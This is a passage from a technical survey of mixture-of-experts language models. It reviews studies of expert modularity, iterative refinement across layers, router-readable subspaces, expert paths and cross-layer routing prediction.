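Such a set can serve more than one task. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this in Cohere's Command A+, which has 128 routed experts per layer. Before removing any experts, they defined families of 16 for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They counted a family as a separate module if removing it damaged its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged any related subject at most a third as much as its own.

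Only the Arabic family passed under the stricter statistical rule. Removing it raised the error by 1.80 nats on Arabic text, compared with an upper limit of 0.64 for random families, and by 0.43 on English. Removing the Spanish family raised the error by 1.29 nats on Spanish, but also by 0.43 on Arabic. The mathematics and code families also had clear effects on their own subjects, but whether those effects counted as selective depended on the measure.

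The test may understate how modular the model is. Salomone and colleagues describe each family as a single set of expert numbers that they blocked in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next, so a family chosen this way could include relevant experts in some layers and unrelated experts in others. Choosing 16 experts separately in each layer would be a better test.

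Specialization may be easier to find for single facts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) identifies the experts involved in answering a question by comparing languages in which the model answers correctly with those in which it fails. Deactivating those experts disrupted the answer significantly more often than deactivating experts identified for another question. The latter did only slightly more damage than deactivating randomly chosen experts. Deactivating the identified experts still left many answers intact, especially those the model gave correctly in more than 80 per cent of the languages.

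## Depth as iterative refinement, and how to test it

DeepSeek-V2-Lite kept most of its accuracy after losing half its experts, perhaps partly because later layers compensated. Iterative refinement predicts this kind of tolerance. Researchers first tested the idea on image classifiers without experts, and later on dense language models. Their results show which effects come from depth alone and so shouldn't be attributed to routing.

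### Refinement in image networks

A residual image network adds the output of each block (a few layers) to a running state, much as a transformer does. The blocks are grouped into stages. The state keeps its size within a stage, and a projection changes that size between stages. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that all blocks in a stage estimate the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate, the others improve it, and the network moves to a new level of representation only at the next stage. If aₖ is the value of a feature after block k and A is the value it converges to, the estimates should be right on average:

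mean(aₖ − A) = 0

Greff and colleagues tested this condition on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network. The mean error was close to zero in the first three of the network's four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the estimates were too low on average.

The condition is easier to meet than it looks, because A is unknown and the obvious substitute is the stage's final output. With that substitute, a feature that changed by random steps with a mean of zero would also pass. Its mean error would be zero, and after k of n steps the spread of its error would be proportional to √(n − k), which falls to zero at the last step. The test can therefore detect a steady drift but can't distinguish refinement from random movement.

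Experiments that remove or reorder layers give better evidence. Greff and colleagues cite one in which removing any layer from a 15-layer network without additive connections raised its error on a ten-class task to about 90 per cent, which is chance. Removing a layer from a residual network usually did little harm, and shuffling layers within the stages of a 110-layer network raised the error only gradually. This makes sense if each block still receives an estimate of the features it was trained on, only slightly worse, instead of a representation unlike those it saw in training.

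Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, worked out which direction the updates should take. Let F be the update that a block adds to the state h, and let L(h) be the loss if the classifier read h directly. For a small update,

L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L(h) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training can reduce the loss by making the second term negative, so updates should tend to point in directions that lower the loss. In four residual networks trained on small images, the cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block and more negative for later blocks. It was about −0.1 for the last block of a 110-layer network.

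Strict iteration applies the same function at every step, so Jastrzębski and colleagues ran that last block 20 extra times. The state grew out of control until they rescaled the block's output. With rescaling, the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but the test loss rose. Accuracy on test images close to the decision boundary, of which there were 51 on average, rose from 43 to 53 per cent, a gain of about five images.

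They also trained a 110-layer network in which most blocks of each stage shared one set of weights. After they gave each step its own normalization, the test error was 6.62 per cent. A 38-layer network with about the same number of parameters had an error of 6.99 per cent, and a 110-layer network with separate weights had 6.13 per cent. Repeating the same operation therefore gave a little under half of the reduction in error from the extra depth, and the rest depended on blocks having different weights.

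### Two claims and five tests

These results bear on two claims that are often conflated under the name "iterative refinement". The *weak claim* is that each layer, on average, moves the state toward the answer. The *uniform claim* is that each layer applies the same kind of operation, for every token. The weak claim can be true even if the uniform claim is false, just as every station on a car assembly line brings the car closer to completion, though one fits doors and another paints.

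Five tests help to separate the claims.

| Test | Measurement | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Downhill updates | Cosine between update and loss gradient, or change in loss after each layer | The weak claim |
| Converging predictions | Distance between a layer's decoded prediction and the final one | The weak claim |
| Small updates | Length of the update divided by length of the state | Neither claim alone, though gradual refinement requires it |
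| Exchangeable layers | Change in output when layers are replaced, reordered or deleted | The uniform claim, but only if one layer can replace another |
| Useful repetition | Change in accuracy when a layer or block runs again | The uniform claim, for that part of the network |

### Downhill updates

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the gradient measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a dense language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95 per cent of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05 but was still far larger than chance would produce, since only one in 20 pairs of random vectors had a cosine below −0.0006.

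The updates point in a direction that lowers the loss, but only slightly. A vector with a cosine of −0.05 with the gradient has only 0.25 per cent (0.05²) of its squared length along the gradient. The rest has no first-order effect on the loss. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable because the gradient depends on the actual next token, which the model can't know. The update may also carry information that later layers use. The measurement supports the weak claim as a tendency but doesn't explain most of each update.

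*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) measures refinement more directly by decoding GPT-2's state after each update on a set of idioms. It finds that nearly all updates lower the loss on average. Part of this result follows from arithmetic. The changes in loss, like log-probability gains, add up to a fixed total, so the average update must lower the loss if the model predicts well. The spread of the improvement over nearly all the updates is informative because the arithmetic does not guarantee it.

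### Converging predictions

The most familiar picture of refinement comes from applying the logit lens to GPT-2, where the predictions decoded from successive layers approach the final prediction almost steadily. Belrose and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for every model. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token itself. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens so consistently that its average prediction diverged from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Intermediate predictions decoded this way therefore fail Greff and colleagues' condition that they be right on average.

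Belrose and colleagues corrected for this with a *tuned lens*, which learns a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

The tuned lens's predictions improved smoothly with depth. However, each layer's A and b are trained to match the model's final output, and they have less remaining computation to approximate at later layers. A network that built an entirely new representation at every layer could therefore show the same smooth curve.

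Moving a tuned lens from one layer to another is more informative, because it tests whether the layers share a representation. In Pythia 12B, lenses usually worked on nearby layers with a modest increase in loss. But layer 4 introduces two coordinates with very high variance. Lenses transferred less well from the layers after it to the layers before it than in the other direction. Neighbouring layers thus mostly use similar representations, with at least one abrupt change.

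The logit lens also misses much of what the early layers do. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied it to several families of dense models and found that predictions stayed very uncertain through the early layers and began to approach the final prediction steadily only around the middle. Yet the state was already improving as a description of the text. A simple classifier that judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences became more accurate through the early layers and did best near the middle.

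### Small updates

In the dense OPT models, the state is much longer than the update that each attention or feed-forward part adds, except in the first layer. *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that the cosine between the state before and after an update is close to 1. This is consistent with gradual refinement, but adding random updates would produce the same result. Suppose the token embedding and every update have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. After 99 updates, the state has length √100 = 10, so the next update is a tenth as long as the state.

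A departure from this smooth decline is more informative. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the relative size of updates in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. Relative size stayed fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Growth of the state alone would not produce such a sharp drop or the later rise.

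Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model performs the same computation in smaller steps. They trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at roughly the same relative depth. This fits refinement in smaller steps, but it would also occur if both models performed a series of quite different operations in the same order.

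### Exchangeable layers

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones. They report that the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy when the changes were away from the ends of the network. Swapping did less damage than deleting, but deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Belrose and colleagues likewise found that deleting any layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first barely raised the loss.

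Tolerance of layer swaps is weaker evidence for the uniform claim than it seems. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes three interventions that studies of layer redundancy often treat as equivalent. For example, suppose one layer always adds the vector a and the next always adds b.

| Intervention | Total update |
|---|---|
| None | a + b |
| Interchange: the two layers trade places | b + a |
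| Replacement: a copy of the second layer takes the first layer's place | 2b |
| Deletion of the first layer | b |

Interchanging a and b changes nothing here, even if they have nothing in common. Interchange tests whether the order of the layers matters. Replacement tests whether one layer can substitute for another, which is much closer to the uniform claim. Deletion tests whether the model still works without a layer's contribution.

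Garcia measured how much replacement and interchange changed the output of trained models, then used each score to choose layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deleting three layers chosen by interchange raised perplexity by 10.2 per cent, compared with 48.1 per cent for three chosen by replacement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of score hardly mattered, with increases of 40.3 per cent for interchange and 39.1 per cent for replacement. A claim that a model's layers are redundant is therefore incomplete without the intervention used to measure redundancy.

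Replacement scores also differ widely between two dense models of similar size. Replacement shifted the output by less than 0.05 nats for 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, but by at least 0.10 nats for every pair in Qwen3-8B. Neighbouring layers are much closer to interchangeable in Llama, although a low score can also mean that both updates have little effect. In Pythia models, the gap between replacement and interchange grew during training. This could be because layers became more specialized, or because their updates came to affect the output more.

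Reordering and deletion leave open whether later layers respond to what earlier ones did. To find out, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's update changed:

change = ‖u′ − u‖ / ‖u‖

Here u is the later layer's normal update and u′ is its update after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later updates considerably, and much more than skipping one in the second half did. When the skip applied only to earlier tokens, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. Yet skipping these late layers changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping early ones did.

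This combination fits poorly with refinement in the strict sense. If each layer corrected the error left by the previous ones, later layers would compensate for a skipped layer. In the simple error-correction model used earlier for missing experts, suppose each layer removes a tenth of the remaining error. After a skip, every later update grows by only 11 per cent, but 20 such layers together recover 88 per cent of the missing correction. Slow correction could therefore explain a weak response from each layer, but not a lasting effect on the output. The late layers look more like independent contributors to a sum, which satisfies the weak claim but is not iteration.

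The evidence comes mainly from ten mathematics problems, and Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts. Late layers may compensate better on a typical token than in these worst cases.

### Useful repetition

If a layer performs a general refining step, running it again should help, or at least do little harm. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tests this in Qwen3-8B by measuring, for every contiguous block of layers, the model's accuracy when it runs the block twice or skips it. Repeating layers 18 to 22 gave the largest improvement on a set of exam questions. But the model's 36 layers form 666 contiguous blocks, and the best of that many noisy scores could exceed the original by luck. The gain would be more convincing if it held on questions that weren't used to choose the block.

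*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing its recipe in advance rather than tuning it to each benchmark. It loops the middle four layers in seven model families and reports improvements. The recipe borrows from Runge–Kutta integration, which evaluates an update at several nearby states and combines the results into one step. This tests whether a better-calculated step helps, a milder test than taking the full step twice. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also keeps the state close to its normal course and finds modest but consistent gains. These precautions resemble the rescaling that Jastrzębski and colleagues needed, though the Qwen3-8B result came from plain repetition.

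How a model acquired its depth matters too. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), repeating middle blocks consistently helped models that had gained layers during training. In a 24-layer model adapted to loop one block of four layers, the best blocks to loop were usually layers 8 to 11 and 12 to 15. Repetition is therefore useful mainly in the middle of the network. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that even models trained to loop tend to go through distinct stages within each pass.

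### Dense models are not uniform either

The uniform claim fails across depth even in dense models, which have no router. The four-stage account that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite comes from Lad and colleagues, who base it on both what the layers of dense models do and how much damage they tolerate. Early attention concentrates on nearby tokens, which helps join fragments into words and names. The next layers build features of the text. From about the middle, neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85 per cent of depth. In the final layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them. The borders between these stages are approximate, but the change in neuron type is hard to reconcile with one repeated operation.

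Csordás and colleagues also found that, after the earliest layers, most updates in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B had a negative cosine with the state, so they partly cancelled it. Around the middle, the cosine became positive and updates began to reinforce the state. At the same depth, the updates became smaller and stopped having much effect on later tokens.

Qwen3-8B has a sharp border much earlier. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, accuracy collapsed when the model repeated or skipped blocks that included layers from both sides of layer 6. Garcia found that deleting layer 6 alone raised perplexity by 73.9 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for layer 17. The studies used different interventions and measures, so their agreement is good evidence that layer 6 does something its neighbours can't replace.

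The part of the uniform claim about tokens has held up better in dense models. Every token passes through the same feed-forward weights, and Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems shift the important computation to deeper layers. They compared mathematics problems of different difficulty and questions requiring different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples at each level. But most of these tests average over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide effects on particular kinds of token.

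A fragile first layer or a change of behaviour near the middle of a mixture-of-experts model is therefore evidence against refinement by routed experts only if a comparable dense model lacks it. To test whether routing itself undermines the uniform claim, researchers would have to apply the five measurements separately to tokens routed to different experts, and compare the variation between these tokens with the variation between tokens in a dense layer.

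## How routing and expert updates change across layers

Dense models also go through stages, so a change of behaviour with depth doesn't by itself show an effect of routing. Unlike dense models, mixture-of-experts models have a router that selects a few experts for each token in every layer, so researchers can check how these choices relate from one layer to the next. Interpretability researchers have separated the part of the state that can affect a router's choices from the part that can't. Engineers who want to load experts into memory before a layer needs them have measured how well the state in one layer predicts which experts the next layer will use.

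### The part of the state that a router can read

A router scores experts with a linear map, so only certain directions in the state affect its scores. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) uses this fact to split the state into two parts that sum to it exactly. In the earlier example with router rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (2, 1, 9) splits into a readable part (2, 1, 0) and an unreadable part (0, 0, 9).

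The rows of a real router aren't perpendicular, so Ye and colleagues first compute its singular value decomposition, R = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space as the router's rows. For a router input n,

readable part = VVᵀn

unreadable part = n − VVᵀn

Multiplying the unreadable part by the router matrix R gives zero, so that part can't affect which experts the layer selects. R has one row per expert, so the readable part has at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b.

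Ye and colleagues call the part the router can read "control" and the rest "content". They propose that control selects the experts while content carries information, and that experts turn one layer's content into the next layer's control. Control alone determines which experts are selected, but each selected expert receives all of n, including control. Ahrac and colleagues found that OLMoE's predictions got worse when they removed the router row's direction from the experts' input, so experts also compute with what the router reads.

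Ye and colleagues ran 2 million tokens of web text through six models with 32 to 128 experts per layer. To see what each part of the state contains, they trained simple classifiers to predict a layer's highest-ranked expert from either part.

| Part used for prediction | Current layer's top expert | Next layer's top expert |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | about 99% | about 35% |
| Unreadable | about 67% | about 65–75% |

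The 99 per cent is a check on the method, because the readable part fully determines the current choice. The 35 per cent is well above the accuracy of random guessing, which would be less than 1 per cent with 128 experts and 3 per cent with 32, although Ye and colleagues describe it as almost no information.

They interpret the bottom row as a hand-off, in which experts use content to prepare the next control signal. The unreadable part's accuracy in predicting the next expert is weak evidence for this, because the same part predicts the current expert about as well, despite having no influence on that choice. It can predict well simply because it is correlated with the readable part and much larger, with 15 times as many dimensions in Qwen3.

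### Does the readable part rotate?

Ye and colleagues also conclude that control "rotates" from layer to layer while content accumulates. They measured the cosine similarity between a token's readable parts at neighbouring layers, and did the same for its unreadable parts. The similarity settled at 0.75 to 0.90 for the unreadable parts and was clearly lower for the readable parts.

However, each layer has its own router, so the two readable parts are projections onto different subspaces. Suppose the state doesn't change at all between two layers, and their routers read unrelated sets of 128 directions out of 2,048. On average, a vector in one readable subspace has only 128/2,048 of its squared length in the other, or about 6 per cent. For a state with no special relation to either router, the expected similarities are

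readable parts: 128 / 2,048 ≈ 0.06

unreadable parts: 1,920 / 2,048 ≈ 0.94

The readable part appears to have changed almost completely, although the state has not changed. With gpt-oss-20b's dimensions, the two values would be 0.01 and 0.99.

Real routers probably overlap more than this. Ye and colleagues found that router weights tend to be largest on the coordinates where the state is largest, with an average correlation of about 0.6, and neighbouring layers may well share some of those coordinates. They don't report the fair control, which would repeat the measurement with random subspaces of the same size. Projecting both states onto the *same* readable subspace would also help. If the projections matched, the information would have stayed in place while the next router read something else; otherwise, the model would have rewritten it.

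Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, tested the idea of rotation more directly. They described each token's readable part by its coordinates within the readable subspace, after removing the one direction that raises all scores equally. Because the choice of axes is arbitrary, they rotated each layer's axes to match the same tokens' coordinates as closely as possible across layers. They then fitted the same linear rule for every layer to predict the coordinates in the next one. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, on text they had not used for fitting.

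| Model | One rule, before alignment | Assuming no change, after alignment | One rule, after alignment | Separate rule for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| OLMoE (fine-tuned) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-tiny-MoE | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| IBM research model with shared experts | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Arbitrary axes would produce low values before alignment even if the state did not change, so those values are not evidence of rotation. In the last column, the separate linear rules for each layer leave 21 to 51 per cent of the variation unexplained. If the readable part only rotated, these rules could reproduce the rotation exactly and R² would be 1, so the readable part also loses or gains information between layers.

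Labzin and colleagues partly supply the missing control for size by comparing the readable subspace with an equally large one spanned by the directions in which states vary most. The next layer's coordinates were much easier to predict in these high-variance directions (R² of 0.79 to 0.86) than in the readable subspace (0.37 to 0.54), although the high-variance directions predicted the current layer's experts less well. This suggests that what routers read changes faster than the bulk of the state. But the high-variance directions may be unusually stable, and a random subspace would show whether the readable directions change faster than typical ones.

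### Expert paths and meaning

If each router reads different directions, a token's expert path could identify its role in the text more precisely than any single expert. Ye and colleagues illustrate this by tracing 500 colons through the top expert in each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers. Some colons were in Python type annotations, some introduced a list or statement, and some were in clock times. The three uses form visibly different bundles of paths. The token is the same each time, so the difference must come from context. However, the three uses also differ in what follows the colon, and Qwen3 wrote digits when Athmaram and colleagues forced it onto a clock-time path in a separate experiment. The paths may therefore partly reflect the token the model is about to produce.

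In a broader test, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens whose top experts matched at every layer from 8 to 16. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese term for blood lipids. They conclude that single experts are polysemantic but expert paths are monosemantic.

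Part of this contrast follows from the number of groups. Sorting tokens by top expert gives at most 32 groups in one layer, but up to 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, across nine layers. Smaller groups tend to be more uniform however the tokens are divided, so a fair comparison would compare paths with another way of dividing the tokens into equally small groups.

In each of the nine layers, Ye and colleagues clustered tokens into 32 groups by the readable part, the unreadable part or the whole state, and then collected the tokens that were grouped together in all nine layers. For each of the three clusterings, they sampled 100 of the resulting clusters, discarded the roughly 5 per cent that an automated scorer couldn't interpret, and counted the distinct tokens among ten examples from each remaining cluster. The average was 4.3 for the readable part, 1.1 for the unreadable part and 1.4 for the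 whole state.

All three versions gave interpretable clusters, but those from the unreadable part mostly repeated a single token, while those from the readable part grouped different words with related functions. Reducing the state to any 32 dimensions might also merge more words, so a random projection would again be a useful baseline. But random merging should make clusters harder to interpret, and these were not, which favours Ye and colleagues' reading. Still, a cluster with 4.3 different tokens among ten examples contains many repeats.

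A token's path through the experts also still carries information about its identity. Ye and colleagues found that the unreadable part holds more information about token, language and position than the readable part does, especially in the middle layers, and infer that routing bypasses such surface features. But Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a small network to recover a token only from the experts selected for it in gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers. The network identified the right token, from a vocabulary of 201,088, in 63.1 per cent of cases. Both results could hold if most of that information comes from the first and last layers, where Ye and colleagues also found more surface information in the readable part, or if many weak signals from the middle layers add up. Nuriyev and Kulp used all the layers together, so their result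 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Paths with linguistic roles also appear in a much smaller model. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) traced each token's top expert through 24 layers of 16 experts and found paths that mostly handle punctuation, names, verbs of speech or expressions of time. They stress that tokens occupy a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁹ possible paths, but this was guaranteed because their sample of about 7 million tokens could follow at most 7 million paths.

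Their entropy figure gives a better idea of how concentrated the paths are. If every token in the sample had its own path, the entropy would be

log₂(7,000,000) ≈ 22.7 bits

and they report 22.2 for ordinary routing. Assuming they estimated it by counting paths, the gap of about half a bit is the average of log₂ c, where c is the number of tokens on a token's path. Any token that shares its path adds at least 1 to this average before division, so at most about half of the tokens can have shared one. A path through the whole model is then often too specific to serve as a label. Shorter bands, such as the nine layers in Ye and colleagues' test, give larger groups, but researchers have to choose where each band begins and ends.

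### Predicting experts one layer ahead

When a model is too large for a graphics processor's memory, engineers keep most experts in slower memory and copy them over when a token is routed to them. They have studied how routing is linked across layers because, if they can predict the next layer's experts, they can start copying them while the current layer is still running.

The simplest prediction applies the next layer's router early. Between two routers, the state changes by

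u_next = u + expert writes + next attention update

and the prediction leaves both updates out:

predicted scores = R_next Norm(u)

*HOBBIT* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that in Mixtral this method identified the next layer's top expert 96 per cent of the time on average, and about 90 per cent of the time two or three layers ahead. So the information that decides the top expert is usually present before the preceding experts have written anything, and their updates rarely change the outcome. This counts against the idea of a hand-off, at least for Mixtral's top expert.

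Results for other models are less uniform. In *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict all four routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE and got between 2.07 and 3.39 of them right, depending on the layer. In *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a predictor that uses the next layer's router weights in Kimi K3, a model with 896 experts in each of 92 layers.

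| Model | Experts to predict | Correct | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | The top one of 8 | 96% | 12.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | All 4 of 60 | 52–85%, by layer | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | All 16 of 896 | 64.7% on average, 1–84% by layer | 1.8% |

These figures don't show that the state changes faster in Kimi K3 than in Mixtral. A token's top expert usually outscores its closest competitor by more than the last selected expert does, so it is easier to predict. Kimi K3 also has 896 experts to Mixtral's eight, so many more of them have similar scores. These differences don't as easily explain the variation between layers within Kimi K3. In its worst layer, the prediction is no better than chance, but average recall across layers is still about twice the 32 to 36 per cent achieved by reusing the previous token's experts in the same layer.

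Routing predictions tend to be least accurate in a model's early layers. *MoEless* (2026) reports that the inputs to successive routers are less similar in these layers and that predictions there are less reliable. Yan and colleagues found the lowest accuracy in both the first and the last layers of Qwen1.5-MoE. *SeqMoE* (2026) reports that accuracy falls rapidly when predicting further ahead, which limits methods of this kind to one to three layers.

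Yu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose in *LayerScope* that layers form three groups. In Mixtral's middle group, states are most similar from one layer to the next, and certain experts are chosen more often than others. In the groups near the input and output, gate weights are more unequal, and the experts chosen in one layer are more closely associated with those chosen in the next. The best way to predict which experts will be chosen also differs by group. In two other models, applying the next layer's router early worked best in the middle group, while a small network that learned associations between tokens and experts did better in the other two.

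Other measurements also divide the layers into regions, though with different boundaries. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated how much information the expert choices of different layers share in gpt-oss-20b. Layers 1 to 7 share a lot with one another, while those around layer 11 share less with the early or late layers. In OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues found that the tokens experts receive become specialized in two phases, one in the early layers and a stronger one in the middle. The tokens that experts promote become much more specialized only in later layers. A layer can therefore route tokens very selectively without its experts promoting distinct sets of next tokens.

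### The average change between layers

Some of the prediction error has a simple cause. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DALI*, averaged the change between successive router inputs over 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text. For each layer this gives one vector m, the same for all tokens, which they add before applying the next router:

m = mean(n_next − n)

predicted scores = R_next (n + m)

The correction adds a fixed amount to each expert's predicted score. Without it, the same wrong experts score too high on token after token. A large constant error of this kind could even explain a layer where prediction fails completely, such as the worst layer in Kimi K3, but nobody has tested this. In Mixtral, the correction brought the inputs closer to the true ones in every layer that Zhu and colleagues list.

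| Layer | Cosine with the true input, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The correction also improved predictions of which experts a batch of tokens would use most. Average accuracy over four language tasks rose from 77.6 to 93.3 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 72.6 to 79.5 per cent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

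The low similarity in the first layer can be explained without routing, because early states contain fewer updates and each new one changes their direction more. If the token embedding and all updates had the same length and were perpendicular, a state that is the sum of k of these vectors would have a cosine of √(k/(k + 2)) with the state two updates later. That is 0.71 at the first router, where k is 2, and 0.97 at the sixteenth, where k is 32. The measured similarities in the middle of Mixtral are well below this baseline, so the updates there must be longer relative to the state, or the normalization must account for some of the difference. Each layer's normalization has its own learned factors, which can change the router's input even when the residual stream stays the same.

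### How similar states can lead to different experts

The selected experts can change even when two states have a cosine of 0.9, because the cosine depends on the whole state while selection depends on differences between scores. For example, a router with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) produces scores of 11 and 9 for the state (10, 1), and 9 and 11 for the state (10, −1). The top expert changes even though the cosine between the two states is 0.98. The large first coordinate dominates the cosine, but it adds the same amount to both scores and so doesn't affect the choice.

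The next layer also has a different router, so the experts can differ even if the state doesn't change. Since expert numbers don't correspond across layers, Gu and colleagues matched experts before comparing them. In their model with ordinary routing, the matched sets of four experts in consecutive layers had a Jaccard overlap of about 48 per cent, or between two and three shared experts. Before matching, chance would give about one. Expert choices are therefore more continuous than they appear from the expert numbers alone.

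Close scores are another source of change. Labzin and colleagues give a condition under which the selection is certain to stay the same:

largest change in any score < ½ (score of expert k − score of expert k + 1)

The scores of a selected expert and an unselected one then can't change enough for the two to trade places. *MoE-CORE* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which runs six of 256 experts. The sixth expert has a normalized score of 2.50 per cent and the seventh has 2.45 per cent, so a very small change could swap them. One example can't show how common such small gaps are, but Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found many changes in sixth place on mathematical text, which suggests that they are frequent.

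The OLMoE results of Labzin and colleagues show that some components change slowly across layers and others change quickly. When they kept only two dimensions of the readable part, their shared rule predicted the next layer's coordinates with an R² of 0.70 but recovered only 32 per cent of that layer's experts. With all 63 dimensions, R² fell to 0.49 while the share of experts recovered rose to 70 per cent. The most predictable dimensions carry a rough description of the token that persists across layers, but the exact set of experts depends on many other dimensions that change faster.

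Researchers could find out which cause matters more by sorting the wrongly predicted experts by how far their scores were from the cut-off. If most errors occurred near the cut-off, the state would be nearly stable and top-k selection would be magnifying small differences. If many occurred far from it, the intervening expert writes and attention updates would be substantially changing where tokens are routed.

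### Refinement and the route a token takes

Of the five tests of refinement, these data are most relevant to update size and whether layers are exchangeable. They can also be used to check Greff and colleagues' condition that every layer's estimate should be right on average.

The updates are small only in a loose sense. For Mixtral, Zhu and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.79 between successive router inputs, which corresponds to an angle of 38 degrees. After the correction for the average change, the cosine is 0.89, or 27 degrees. If the remaining change were perpendicular to the corrected input, it would be about half as long as that input. Both cosines reflect a layer's expert writes and the next attention update together, so they don't show how much the experts contribute.

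Greff and colleagues' condition fails if it applies to the coordinates of the router's input. Suppose every layer's estimate aₖ of a value A were right on average. Then

mean(aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) = mean(aₖ₊₁ − A) − mean(aₖ − A) = 0

and the average change m would be zero. Adding it would have no effect, but it improves the match in every listed layer of Mixtral. This is weaker evidence against refinement than it seems. A shift that is the same for all tokens carries no information about any one of them, and later layers can easily allow for it. The tuned lens includes an offset for each layer for the same reason. The result rules out refinement in fixed coordinates, but the model could still refine its estimate while the coordinates drift.

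Layers follow related rules over short distances but are not interchangeable, though the evidence is mixed. Labzin and colleagues' single rule for all layers explains 79 to 90 per cent as much variation as separate rules for each layer. This suggests a uniform process, but persistence accounts for a good part of the agreement, since assuming no change at all explains 28 to 78 per cent as much. When they shared or averaged the router weights of different layers in the trained models, quality fell sharply. When they replaced the readable part with a prediction from earlier layers, the loss rose by only 0.007 over five layers of Granite, but by 0.30 over ten layers of Phi-tiny-MoE.

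The effects of removing experts in OLMoE and the log-probability gains in Qwen1.5-MoE also grow with depth. But dense models change with depth too, so these trends aren't evidence against refinement by routed experts in particular.

None of these studies compares updates across routes to test whether a layer does the same kind of work for every token, which is the part of the uniform claim most relevant to routing. Zhu and colleagues' method could be extended to do so. For each expert i, researchers would compute the average change mᵢ over the tokens sent to it, then check on new text whether mᵢ predicts the next state better than the common average m. A large improvement would mean that the update depends strongly on the route. A dense model would again serve as the control, with its tokens grouped by the similarity of their states.

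## What models trained with different routing or depth show

Sorting a finished model's updates by route can show that the updates differ, but not what the model would have learned with different routing. To find that out, researchers train several models on the same data with the same compute budget, changing one part of the design. Training several models takes a lot of compute, so most of these experiments use small ones.

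### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer passes its state through one stack of layers more than once. A dense layer applies the same weights on every pass, which builds a version of the uniform claim into the model. But in an expert layer, the router can select different experts on the second pass, so the same layer can perform two different functions.

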